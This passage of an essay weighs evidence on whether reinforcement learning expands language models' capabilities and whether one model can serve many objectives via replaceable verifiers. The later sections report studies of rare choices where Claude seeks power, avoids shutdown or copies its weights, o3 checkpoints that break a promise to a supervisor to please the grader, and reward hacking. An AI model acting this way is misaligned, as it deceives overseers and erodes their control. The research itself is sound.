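*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reports a much larger change in the other direction. Its method has three rounds, each starting with 256 samples per training problem to find the problems that the model rarely or never solves. A teacher model writes worked solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems. The model trains first on the worked solutions and then with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

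The five base models failed a total of 538 test problems with 256 samples per problem, counting each model's failures separately. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these. The total number of unsolved problems fell to 350, so the models also failed 38 problems they had solved before. A split of 226 to 38 is far too uneven to be chance, even though the study did not resample the base models as a control. The curriculum raised average coverage at 256 samples by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

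The result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone added the new solutions. The teacher's worked solutions may have been responsible, and the study did not test a version that used them without reinforcement learning. The breakdown of unsolved problems by model is also doubtful. The study counts 86 for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but its benchmark scores for that model imply only 53. Across all five models, the scores imply a total similar to the study's count.

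Some of the gains may also have come from better presentation rather than better mathematics. With one sample, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, solved 15.2% of MATH-500 before the curriculum, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, solved 49.8%. This low score suggests that something like a length limit or the required answer format was holding the reasoning model back. Formatting had also mattered in tests by Chen and colleagues, where the base model's scores rose on every benchmark when they accepted a response if any of the answers it marked as final was correct.

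Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested whether the pattern that Yue and colleagues found holds when one step depends on the result of another. Their model could search a small collection of paragraphs before answering. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it must first find out who the director is, and repeated attempts with only one search each cannot replace the second search. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions and then gave it 64 attempts per test question, with up to five searches per attempt.

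On 100 questions that needed two dependent searches, the untrained model was slightly ahead with one attempt, at 36.3% to 33.5%. With 64 attempts, the trained model solved 81 and the untrained model 77. This is the reverse of the usual crossover, but the difference is only five questions gained and one lost. If training had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On 100 maths problems with no search tool, unlike anything in its training, the trained model gained three problems and lost three. That gives an idea of how many problems can switch between solved and unsolved when coverage stays the same.

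On questions that needed two independent searches, the trained model also gained five and lost one. Across both kinds of search question, it gained ten and lost two, and a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. Training therefore probably raised coverage on search questions, but there is little evidence that it helped more when one search depended on another.

The type of training made a clearer difference. Zhai and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on expert solutions to the same 200 questions, and its coverage of the dependent-search questions fell to 73. The model trained with GRPO solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model missed, and missed only one that the fine-tuned model solved. Fine-tuning also made the searches more repetitive. Across 64 attempts at a question, the fine-tuned model used 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared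 with 40 for the untrained model and 46 for the one trained with GRPO.

Zhai and colleagues say that GRPO expanded the model's capability, but their explanation is that it made some of the base model's existing strategies more common. Both can be true only if "capability" means success within a limited number of attempts. Their formal definition of expansion requires a problem that the base model can't solve in any number of attempts. Failing 64 times doesn't show that the base model would never succeed, and making existing strategies more common can't produce a solution whose probability was zero.

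How familiar a task is may matter too. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on GURU, their set of 92,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, tables and predicting what a program will do. Whether the trained or the base model had higher coverage depended on the task, the size of the model and sampling settings such as temperature. Both trained models had higher coverage than their base models on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues, for example, who lives in which house. Cheng and colleagues think such puzzles are less common in the text that models learn from.

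Cheng and colleagues also trained models on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time. Scores in mathematics, programming and science often rose even when the training problems came from another domain. Scores in logic, tables and program prediction improved much only with training on the same kind of problem. They suggest that RLVR brings out existing abilities in familiar domains and teaches new ones in unfamiliar domains. The claim about familiar domains is convincing, since logic puzzles can't teach a model much mathematics. It is less certain that RLVR teaches new abilities, because a latent ability could still need training on the right kind of problem to bring it out.

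### Better steps and longer solutions

The dispute assumes that there is a clear difference between making old skills more reliable and acquiring new ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that the first can produce the second. When several independent steps all have to be right, as in Burnham's ten-step example, a moderate improvement at each step makes an enormous difference to the whole solution. The five-step row below is their own example:

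| Steps | p with 30% success per step | p with 70% success per step | Increase in p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 2.3 times |
| 5 | 1 in 412 | 1 in 6 | 69 times |
| 10 | 1 in 169,000 | 1 in 35 | 4,800 times |
| 20 | 1 in 29 billion | 1 in 1,250 | 23 million times |

To test this, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on calculations in four invented systems, one of which represented moves along a line with coded letters. The 12,800 training problems each had a single operation, and the 800 test problems had two to five. They counted a problem as newly solvable only if the base model had failed in all 128 samples and the trained model succeeded in at least 12.5% of its own. Of the problems the base models had failed, 22.6% met this standard, with an average success rate of about 60%.

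Going from 0 correct samples out of 128 to 16 or more is much better evidence of improvement than a single success in 256 samples. This would almost never happen if the chance of a correct sample had stayed the same, so these gains don't come from resampling the base model. A model's success on whole problems also correlated with the product of its success rates on the separate steps (0.69 to 0.96).

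However, the models' average reward started close to zero, even on single operations, and then rose sharply during training. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning the notation or the required answer format, rather than from learning to carry out the steps reliably. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had previously done well.

Wang and colleagues say that a model lacks a capability if it fails despite exhaustive sampling, and they treat 128 failures as sufficient evidence. By this standard, the model with a 30% chance at each of five steps would usually count as unable to solve the problem, because it would fail in all 128 samples 73% of the time. With 1,000 samples, it would have a 91% chance of solving it. The model could already solve the problem before training if given enough samples, so RLVR seems only to have made an existing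 solution more common.

If the problem has 20 steps, the model would need about 1,250 samples on average to solve it after training, and no realistic number would have been enough before. RLVR seems to have created an ability here, even though it made exactly the same improvement to each step. Whether training has "sharpened" an old skill or "added" a new one therefore depends partly on the length of the problem and the number of samples.

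### Why coverage shrinks and how to protect it

Chen and colleagues argue that standard RLVR loses coverage because most of its updates go to problems the model can already solve with enough samples. If a model gets one of eight training samples right, its estimated success rate on that problem is 1/8, which makes it almost certain to solve the problem within 256 samples. Further training on the problem can make success more reliable but can't noticeably improve coverage. Meanwhile, training most often reinforces the solutions that already appear most often, and alternatives become rarer.

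In their experiment, later training reduced coverage and barely improved single-sample success. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, average single-sample success on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage with 256 samples fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping training early prevented some of the drop in coverage.

They then designed a method that gives most weight to problems with few or no correct training samples and skips those with at least four correct out of eight. It also gives correct samples less weight than wrong ones. These are the results for the same base model:

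| Benchmark | One sample, before and after | 256 samples, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% → 75.6% | 96.2% → 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% → 37.1% | 78.5% → 78.5% |
| Minerva | 24.4% → 37.1% | 80.9% → 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% → 9.9% | 53.3% → 63.3% |

On the first three benchmarks, training changed the model's default behaviour considerably but left coverage almost unchanged. We would expect this if default behaviour and coverage can change independently, although an unchanged total could include gains on some problems and losses on others. On the AIME, coverage rose by only three problems out of 30. The standard methods reduced coverage on the same benchmarks, so whether the two can be separated seems to depend on how a model is trained.

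Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, trained models on 25,000 programming problems and also found that the balance between correct and wrong samples matters. Putting more weight on correct samples made the models' outputs less varied, because correct solutions tend to resemble one another. The outputs stayed varied when wrong samples got more weight, and early progress was fast, but coverage with 100 samples later dropped. They got better results by changing the balance during training. The randomness of a model's output did not predict its coverage with 100 samples, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding that a higher temperature did not restore the lost coverage.

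Loss of coverage can also stall a model's improvement. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can make the best response to a prompt extremely rare even while the average reward rises, which they call coverage collapse. In their example, the base model needs at most six samples on average to produce an optimal response, but training makes that number exponentially large. Progress then almost stops because the model so rarely produces the response it needs to learn from.

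Average reward can rise while coverage falls. Suppose a model gives the best response, worth 1, 10% of the time; a good response, worth 0.9, 70% of the time; and a useless response, worth 0, 20% of the time. Training initially strengthens the good response faster than the best one because the good response is much more common. After one update with a step size of 1, the average reward rises from 0.73 to 0.76, but the probability of the best response falls from 10% to 9.7%. Huang and colleagues' theorem shows that in unfavourable cases, a decline like this can continue for a long time.

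Developers often add a penalty on the trained model's KL divergence from a reference model, usually the base model. Huang and colleagues prove that this penalty does not prevent the collapse. It has to be weak enough for the trained model to end up far from the base model, and a penalty that weak also lets the best response become very rare during training.

Their remedy is to train the model with a strong penalty, make the result the new reference, and repeat. Each stage allows only a small change, which protects the best response, but many small changes can add up to a large one. For a simplified class of models in which training adjusts only how fixed features are combined, Huang and colleagues prove that several such algorithms efficiently find nearly optimal responses if the base model already gives such responses often enough.

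The theorem does not directly explain the losses that Yue and colleagues found. RLVR rewards are usually 0 or 1, so the average reward on a single problem equals p, and the two can't move in opposite directions. Yue and colleagues also tested the models on mathematical problems that were not used in training, so the models could lose coverage on them only through updates made for other problems. The theorem's example has only one prompt, so it does not include this kind of interference.

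## Whether the same samples serve other objectives

Nearly all the coverage studies count correct answers, which the models' training also encouraged. Their curves therefore can't test step 4 of the argument, which claims that the same samples would serve a different objective equally well. Some research varies the objective, but it also varies something else, such as the prompt or the model's weights, so the evidence on this claim is indirect.

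### Changing only the verifier

For a direct test, an experimenter would keep the model, the prompt and the sampling settings fixed, draw one large pool of samples and run several verifiers over it. The share that each verifier accepts is an estimate of p for its objective. The number of samples needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is then

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

which is close to 3/p when p is small. If the objectives are equally difficult and the verifiers equally reliable, a neutral model needs about the same n for each.

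In this invented example, a prompt asks for a program that sorts a list of dates, and three verifiers judge the same samples:

| What the verifier accepts | p | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Any correct program | 0.3 | 9 |
| A correct program as short as the shortest known one | 0.01 | 299 |
| A correct program that names every variable after a bird | 0.00001 | About 300,000 |

A pool of 300,000 samples would contain about 90,000 correct programs, 3,000 of the shortest length and 3 with bird names. The same model can meet all three objectives without retraining or a reworded prompt, but finding a program with bird names takes about 30,000 times as many samples as finding a correct one.

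Asking for bird names directly might raise p to nearly 0.3, but that would be a different experiment, because a new prompt changes the sampling distribution. The prompt works because training has made the model inclined to follow instructions, much as AlphaCode's training made it respond to the "CORRECT SOLUTION" label. Success on request shows that the model has the skill and uses it when asked. It doesn't show whether a verifier could find the same skill in samples from a model that was not inclined to help with that objective.

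### Objectives of equal difficulty

The bird names also show why p is a poor measure of difficulty. Any programmer can rename the variables in a correct program, whereas finding the shortest program takes skill. Yet programs with bird names are 1,000 times rarer in the pool, because the prompt doesn't ask for them and people seldom write them. Using p to define difficulty would also make the test circular, since every model would be neutral by definition.

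Other measures of an objective's difficulty have their own problems. An experimenter could ask the model for each objective explicitly and compare success rates, but an objective would look harder than it is if the model were reluctant to pursue it. Fine-tuning a copy of the model for each objective might overcome the reluctance, but it might also teach the copy the skill. The time people need to achieve each objective doesn't depend on the model, but different things are hard for people and models.

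Mirror-image objectives avoid much of this. In a board game where red and blue start from identical positions and the first mover is random, swapping the colours turns a strategy for red into an equally good one for blue. An evaluator could prompt a model for a program that plays one side, without specifying which, and use either a verifier that accepts only programs that play well for red or one that accepts only programs that play well for blue. Suppose that p is 0.05 for both colours in a base model, and that training on red wins changes it to 0.4 for red and 0.002 for blue. The number of samples needed for a 95% chance of at least one good program then falls from 59 to 6 for red and rises from 59 to about 1,500 for blue. Comparing the two models shows how training affected neutrality, and it doesn't require measuring how hard the game is.

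No sample can pass two incompatible verifiers, so the two success rates also can't add up to more than 1. If training raises p for red to 0.99, p for blue can be at most 0.01, and a 95% chance of getting a good blue program then takes at least 299 samples. With a fixed prompt, a model that reliably does one thing therefore can't be equally likely to do the opposite. It remains uncertain whether the neglected objective takes hundreds of samples or billions.

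### Reward models as replaceable verifiers

A developer can train a reward model on people's preferences about many kinds of output, including some that nobody can write a test for. This makes best-of-N with a reward model the most flexible way to change the objective by changing the verifier. Its weakness is reward hacking, in which the selected output scores highly because of a flaw in the reward model rather than because it is good.

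In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the quality of the selected output can fall short of a target distribution of good responses. If quality runs from 0 to 1, and we leave out constants and logarithms, the limit is

$$\frac{C}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

C is the coverage coefficient, which grows as good responses get rarer, and ε is the reward model's typical error. More samples reduce the first term but increase the second, because they make reward hacking more likely.

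With C = 100 and ε = 0.001, this expression reaches its minimum of 0.09 at about 3,400 samples and rises to 0.32 by 100,000. For an objective whose good responses are 100 times rarer, with an equally accurate reward model, the minimum is 0.41, at about 74,000 samples. So an objective that the model covers poorly needs more samples, and the result may be worse even with the best N. A tighter limit applies when every response is either right or wrong, but it also grows with C.

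These are worst-case limits, but the same pattern appears in practice. When Huang and colleagues used a reward model to select answers to GSM8K problems, accuracy first rose with N and then fell, even though the selected answers scored highly. They designed another method that accepts a sample with a probability that depends on how far its score exceeds a threshold. This limits how much selection can raise the probability of any one output, so the method's guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows, even when the reward model is faulty. Up to a constant factor, this guarantee is the best any selection method can achieve, but it still depends on C, so a poorly covered objective remains harder to reach than a well-covered one.

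Sriraman and Block reply that average quality is often the wrong measure, because most reward models learn from comparisons between pairs of outputs rather than numerical grades. They use the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the selected output to another one, such as a fresh sample from the same model. By this measure, best-of-N is optimal if N is well chosen, and Huang and colleagues' method can be much worse. Best-of-N is still subject to reward hacking at large N, and Sriraman and Block propose a variant to prevent it.

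Win rate makes every model look neutral between objectives, because it compares the selected output only with the model's other outputs. If a perfect judge never declares a tie, the best of N samples beats a fresh one with probability N/(N+1), whatever the objective. With 99 samples the win rate is 99%, whether the judge prefers correct programs, short ones or ones that mention birds. But the best of 99 programs for an unusual purpose may still be useless for it.

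Neither paper tests neutrality directly. Both use a reward model to approximate a single true objective, and the theory concerns the errors in that approximation. An experimenter could adapt the setup by scoring the same pool of samples with reward models for different objectives, as long as the scores had an absolute meaning.

### One model, many scoring functions

Program search provides the best evidence that one model can serve many objectives. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe a system called FunSearch. They used a language model that Google had trained on a large amount of code and did not train it further on their problems. To set an objective, the user writes a function called "evaluate", which gives each candidate program a score. The system then repeats these steps:

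1. It picks two earlier programs from its database, favouring those with high scores, and puts them in the prompt in order of score, labelled as versions 0 and 1.
2. The model writes the next version.
3. The system runs the new program, scores it with "evaluate" and stores it if it is valid.

In the cap set problem, the aim is to find the largest set of points in an n-dimensional grid, with three positions along each dimension, such that no three points lie on a line. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used FunSearch to find a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. With a different "evaluate" function, FunSearch produced rules for packing items into bins as they arrive that beat widely used ones. They also applied it to two further mathematical problems. They drew around a million samples to get their results.

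The model's weights stayed the same for all these objectives, but the prompts changed. Each round of selection puts better programs into the next prompt, which moves the sampling distribution towards the objective. This makes FunSearch much more powerful than best-of-N. The N-fold bound applies only within a round. If each round of 1,000 samples contributes up to 10 bits, ten rounds could contribute up to 100 bits, provided the model keeps building on the programs it sees. That depends on its tendency to continue a series of improving versions with another improvement.

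The user can also build knowledge of the problem into the prompt, for example by adding comments that describe it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues got much better results when they wrote a fixed outline of the program and had the model write only the most important function. For cap sets, the outline adds points one at a time and skips any that would make the set invalid, so the model only has to write a function that ranks the points.

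*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's successor system, states the task more explicitly. The system uses two Gemini models, and the user again supplies the scoring function. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It was also used for four engineering tasks at Google. In one, it produced a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. In another, it made an operation used in training Gemini 23% faster.

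The range of these objectives is impressive, since they have little in common beyond a score that a computer can calculate. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve in algebraic geometry, notes that the system optimises whatever its scoring program measures. But an AlphaEvolve prompt can also include written instructions, equations, research papers and the scores of earlier programs. When Novikov and colleagues wanted matrix multiplication methods with integer or half-integer entries, they rounded the entries during scoring and also asked for such solutions in the prompt.

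They also tested the system with parts removed. In one version, the model received the same initial program every time, which is close to ordinary repeated sampling. In another, the prompt contained no explicit description of the problem. Both versions did worse than the full system on both tasks tested, matrix multiplication and packing spheres around a central sphere. So the scoring function can still guide the search when the prompt contains less information about the objective, but less effectively. They did not report a version with both changes, which would have been closer to the fixed-prompt test.

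Changing the scoring function can also take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding the scores that best guided it to valid solutions. The results may also need a separate check. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a search for a better bound on how fast the work of multiplying large matrices must grow with their size. Each candidate program took about five hours to run, and the researchers then verified the final bound in exact arithmetic to rule out rounding errors.

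All these objectives, such as higher speed, denser packing or less waste, are things people ordinarily want from code, and the models' training data contain many programs written for similar purposes. None of the tasks compared an objective that training favoured with an equally difficult one that training discouraged, so the models could be strongly biased towards the favoured kind and still have succeeded.

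### Rare choices

Jones and colleagues studied behaviour that developers don't want, although they varied the prompts rather than the verifier. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer uses to set up a model for a particular use, such as sales or medicine. They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions with two possible actions, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying its weights elsewhere. For each pairing of system prompt and question, they measured the probability that the model would choose the undesirable action.

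They tried to predict the highest probability among tens of thousands of system prompts after testing at most 1,000. They converted each probability p to −log(−log p), which tends to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, and extended a line fitted to the ten highest values. The predictions were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 on questions where no tested prompt had raised the probability above 0.5. A simpler method had errors of 0.12 and 0.18, respectively.

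Questions like these are useful for testing neutrality because choosing either action takes the same skill. If a model picks the undesirable action with probability 0.001, a verifier looking for that action needs about 3,000 samples, while a verifier looking for the other action almost always needs only one. But choosing between two letters takes hardly any competence. The results suggest that the frequency of rare choices can be forecast, but they provide little evidence about whether a model could carry out a difficult plan for a purpose it seldom chooses.

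Measuring very small probabilities by counting also takes many samples. Finding 100 programs with bird names, for example, would take about 10 million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a method from statistical physics called multilevel splitting, which treats a rare event as a series of less rare steps. An event with a probability of one in a million might consist of six steps, each with a one in ten chance of following the last. Estimating each step separately takes far fewer samples than counting occurrences of the whole event, so such methods might make it practical to test objectives that a model's samples very rarely meet.

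### Training that favours the grader

Reinforcement learning can make a model's output depend more on what the model has learned about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed.

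Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it needed the tool to finish. The table shows how often it broke the promise. The last column gives the number of samples that a verifier would need for a 95% chance of finding a run in which the model kept its promise, if every other run counts as one:

| Checkpoint | What the documents said the grader rewards | Promise broken | Samples needed |
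|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Honesty | 24% | 3 |
| Early | Completing the task | 40% | 4 |
| Late | Honesty | 9% | 2 |
| Late | Completing the task | 87% | 22 |

Early in training, the documents made little difference to how many samples it took to find an honest run. By the late checkpoint, it took 11 times as many samples when the documents said that the grader preferred completion. This counts against neutrality, because the verifier and the task are the same in both cases, and the number of samples needed depends on what the model has learned about the reward.

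Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with preferences unrelated to honesty, such as whether code uses single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints increasingly followed the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers. If the model had become more responsive to new documents in general, those results would probably have changed too.

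The method is a limited test of neutrality. Fine-tuning on the documents changes the weights, so Højmark and colleagues did not sample one fixed model. They tested mainly coding tasks, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The bias is modest by the standards of repeated sampling, since drawing 22 samples still takes little compute. It could be much larger for objectives that training penalised directly, but the experiment doesn't measure that.

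The late checkpoint seems to apply much the same coding skill to whatever it has learned the grader rewards, and changing a few learned facts about the grader redirects that skill. This is a kind of separation between competence and objective, so a defender of the hidden-competence argument could welcome the result. But the change is to what the model has learned, before it produces any samples, whereas in step 2 of the argument an outside verifier selects from samples that don't depend on the verifier's criteria.

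### From a replaceable verifier to orthogonality

A model with a replaceable verifier supports part of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. FunSearch used the same unchanged model to find large cap sets and good packing rules, and the user chose which to search for. Such cases need explaining if a given level of competence always comes with one particular objective. At least some competent systems can serve several objectives, as long as a program can check the results with little compute and the model's samples include successes, or partial successes that a search can build on.

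Those conditions exclude many objectives. To select a business plan for its profits over ten years, a verifier would have to wait ten years or predict the outcome. Prediction takes knowledge of customers, competitors and the economy, so much of the system's intelligence would have to be in the verifier, which would no longer be a simple, replaceable check. Armstrong's thought experiment avoids this difficulty by assuming an Oracle that predicts consequences accurately.

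Coverage also limits how competent the combined system can be at a given objective. If training has made good solutions for one objective far rarer than for another that is equally difficult, the system can be very capable at the second and still fail at the first with any realistic number of samples. A stronger model might do better at both, but its training will also favour some objectives over others. We therefore can't conclude from today's models that more competent systems will still be able to serve every objective.

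A verifier is also not quite the same as a final goal in Bostrom's sense, which guides an agent's choices across many situations. A verifier judges one output at a time and does nothing between tasks. Someone could build a larger system that repeatedly chooses tasks, samples plans and carries out the ones the verifier scores highest. That system would be more like an agent with a goal, but its success would depend on the quality of the plans at every stage.

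Defenders of the thesis can reply that unlimited samples and a perfect verifier would remove these practical obstacles, and that the thesis is only about what is possible in principle. This reply protects the thesis, because even if one model needs a billion samples for some objective, another possible agent might pursue it efficiently.

But the same reply removes most of the support that repeated sampling seemed to give the thesis. Under those conditions even random typing would succeed, so the model's competence no longer matters. The sampling results are informative only because models succeed within a realistic number of samples, and within that number the objective matters. Defenders can support the thesis in other ways, such as with Armstrong's argument or the design of an agent with a replaceable utility function, neither of which depends on how often a language model succeeds in 1,000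 tries.
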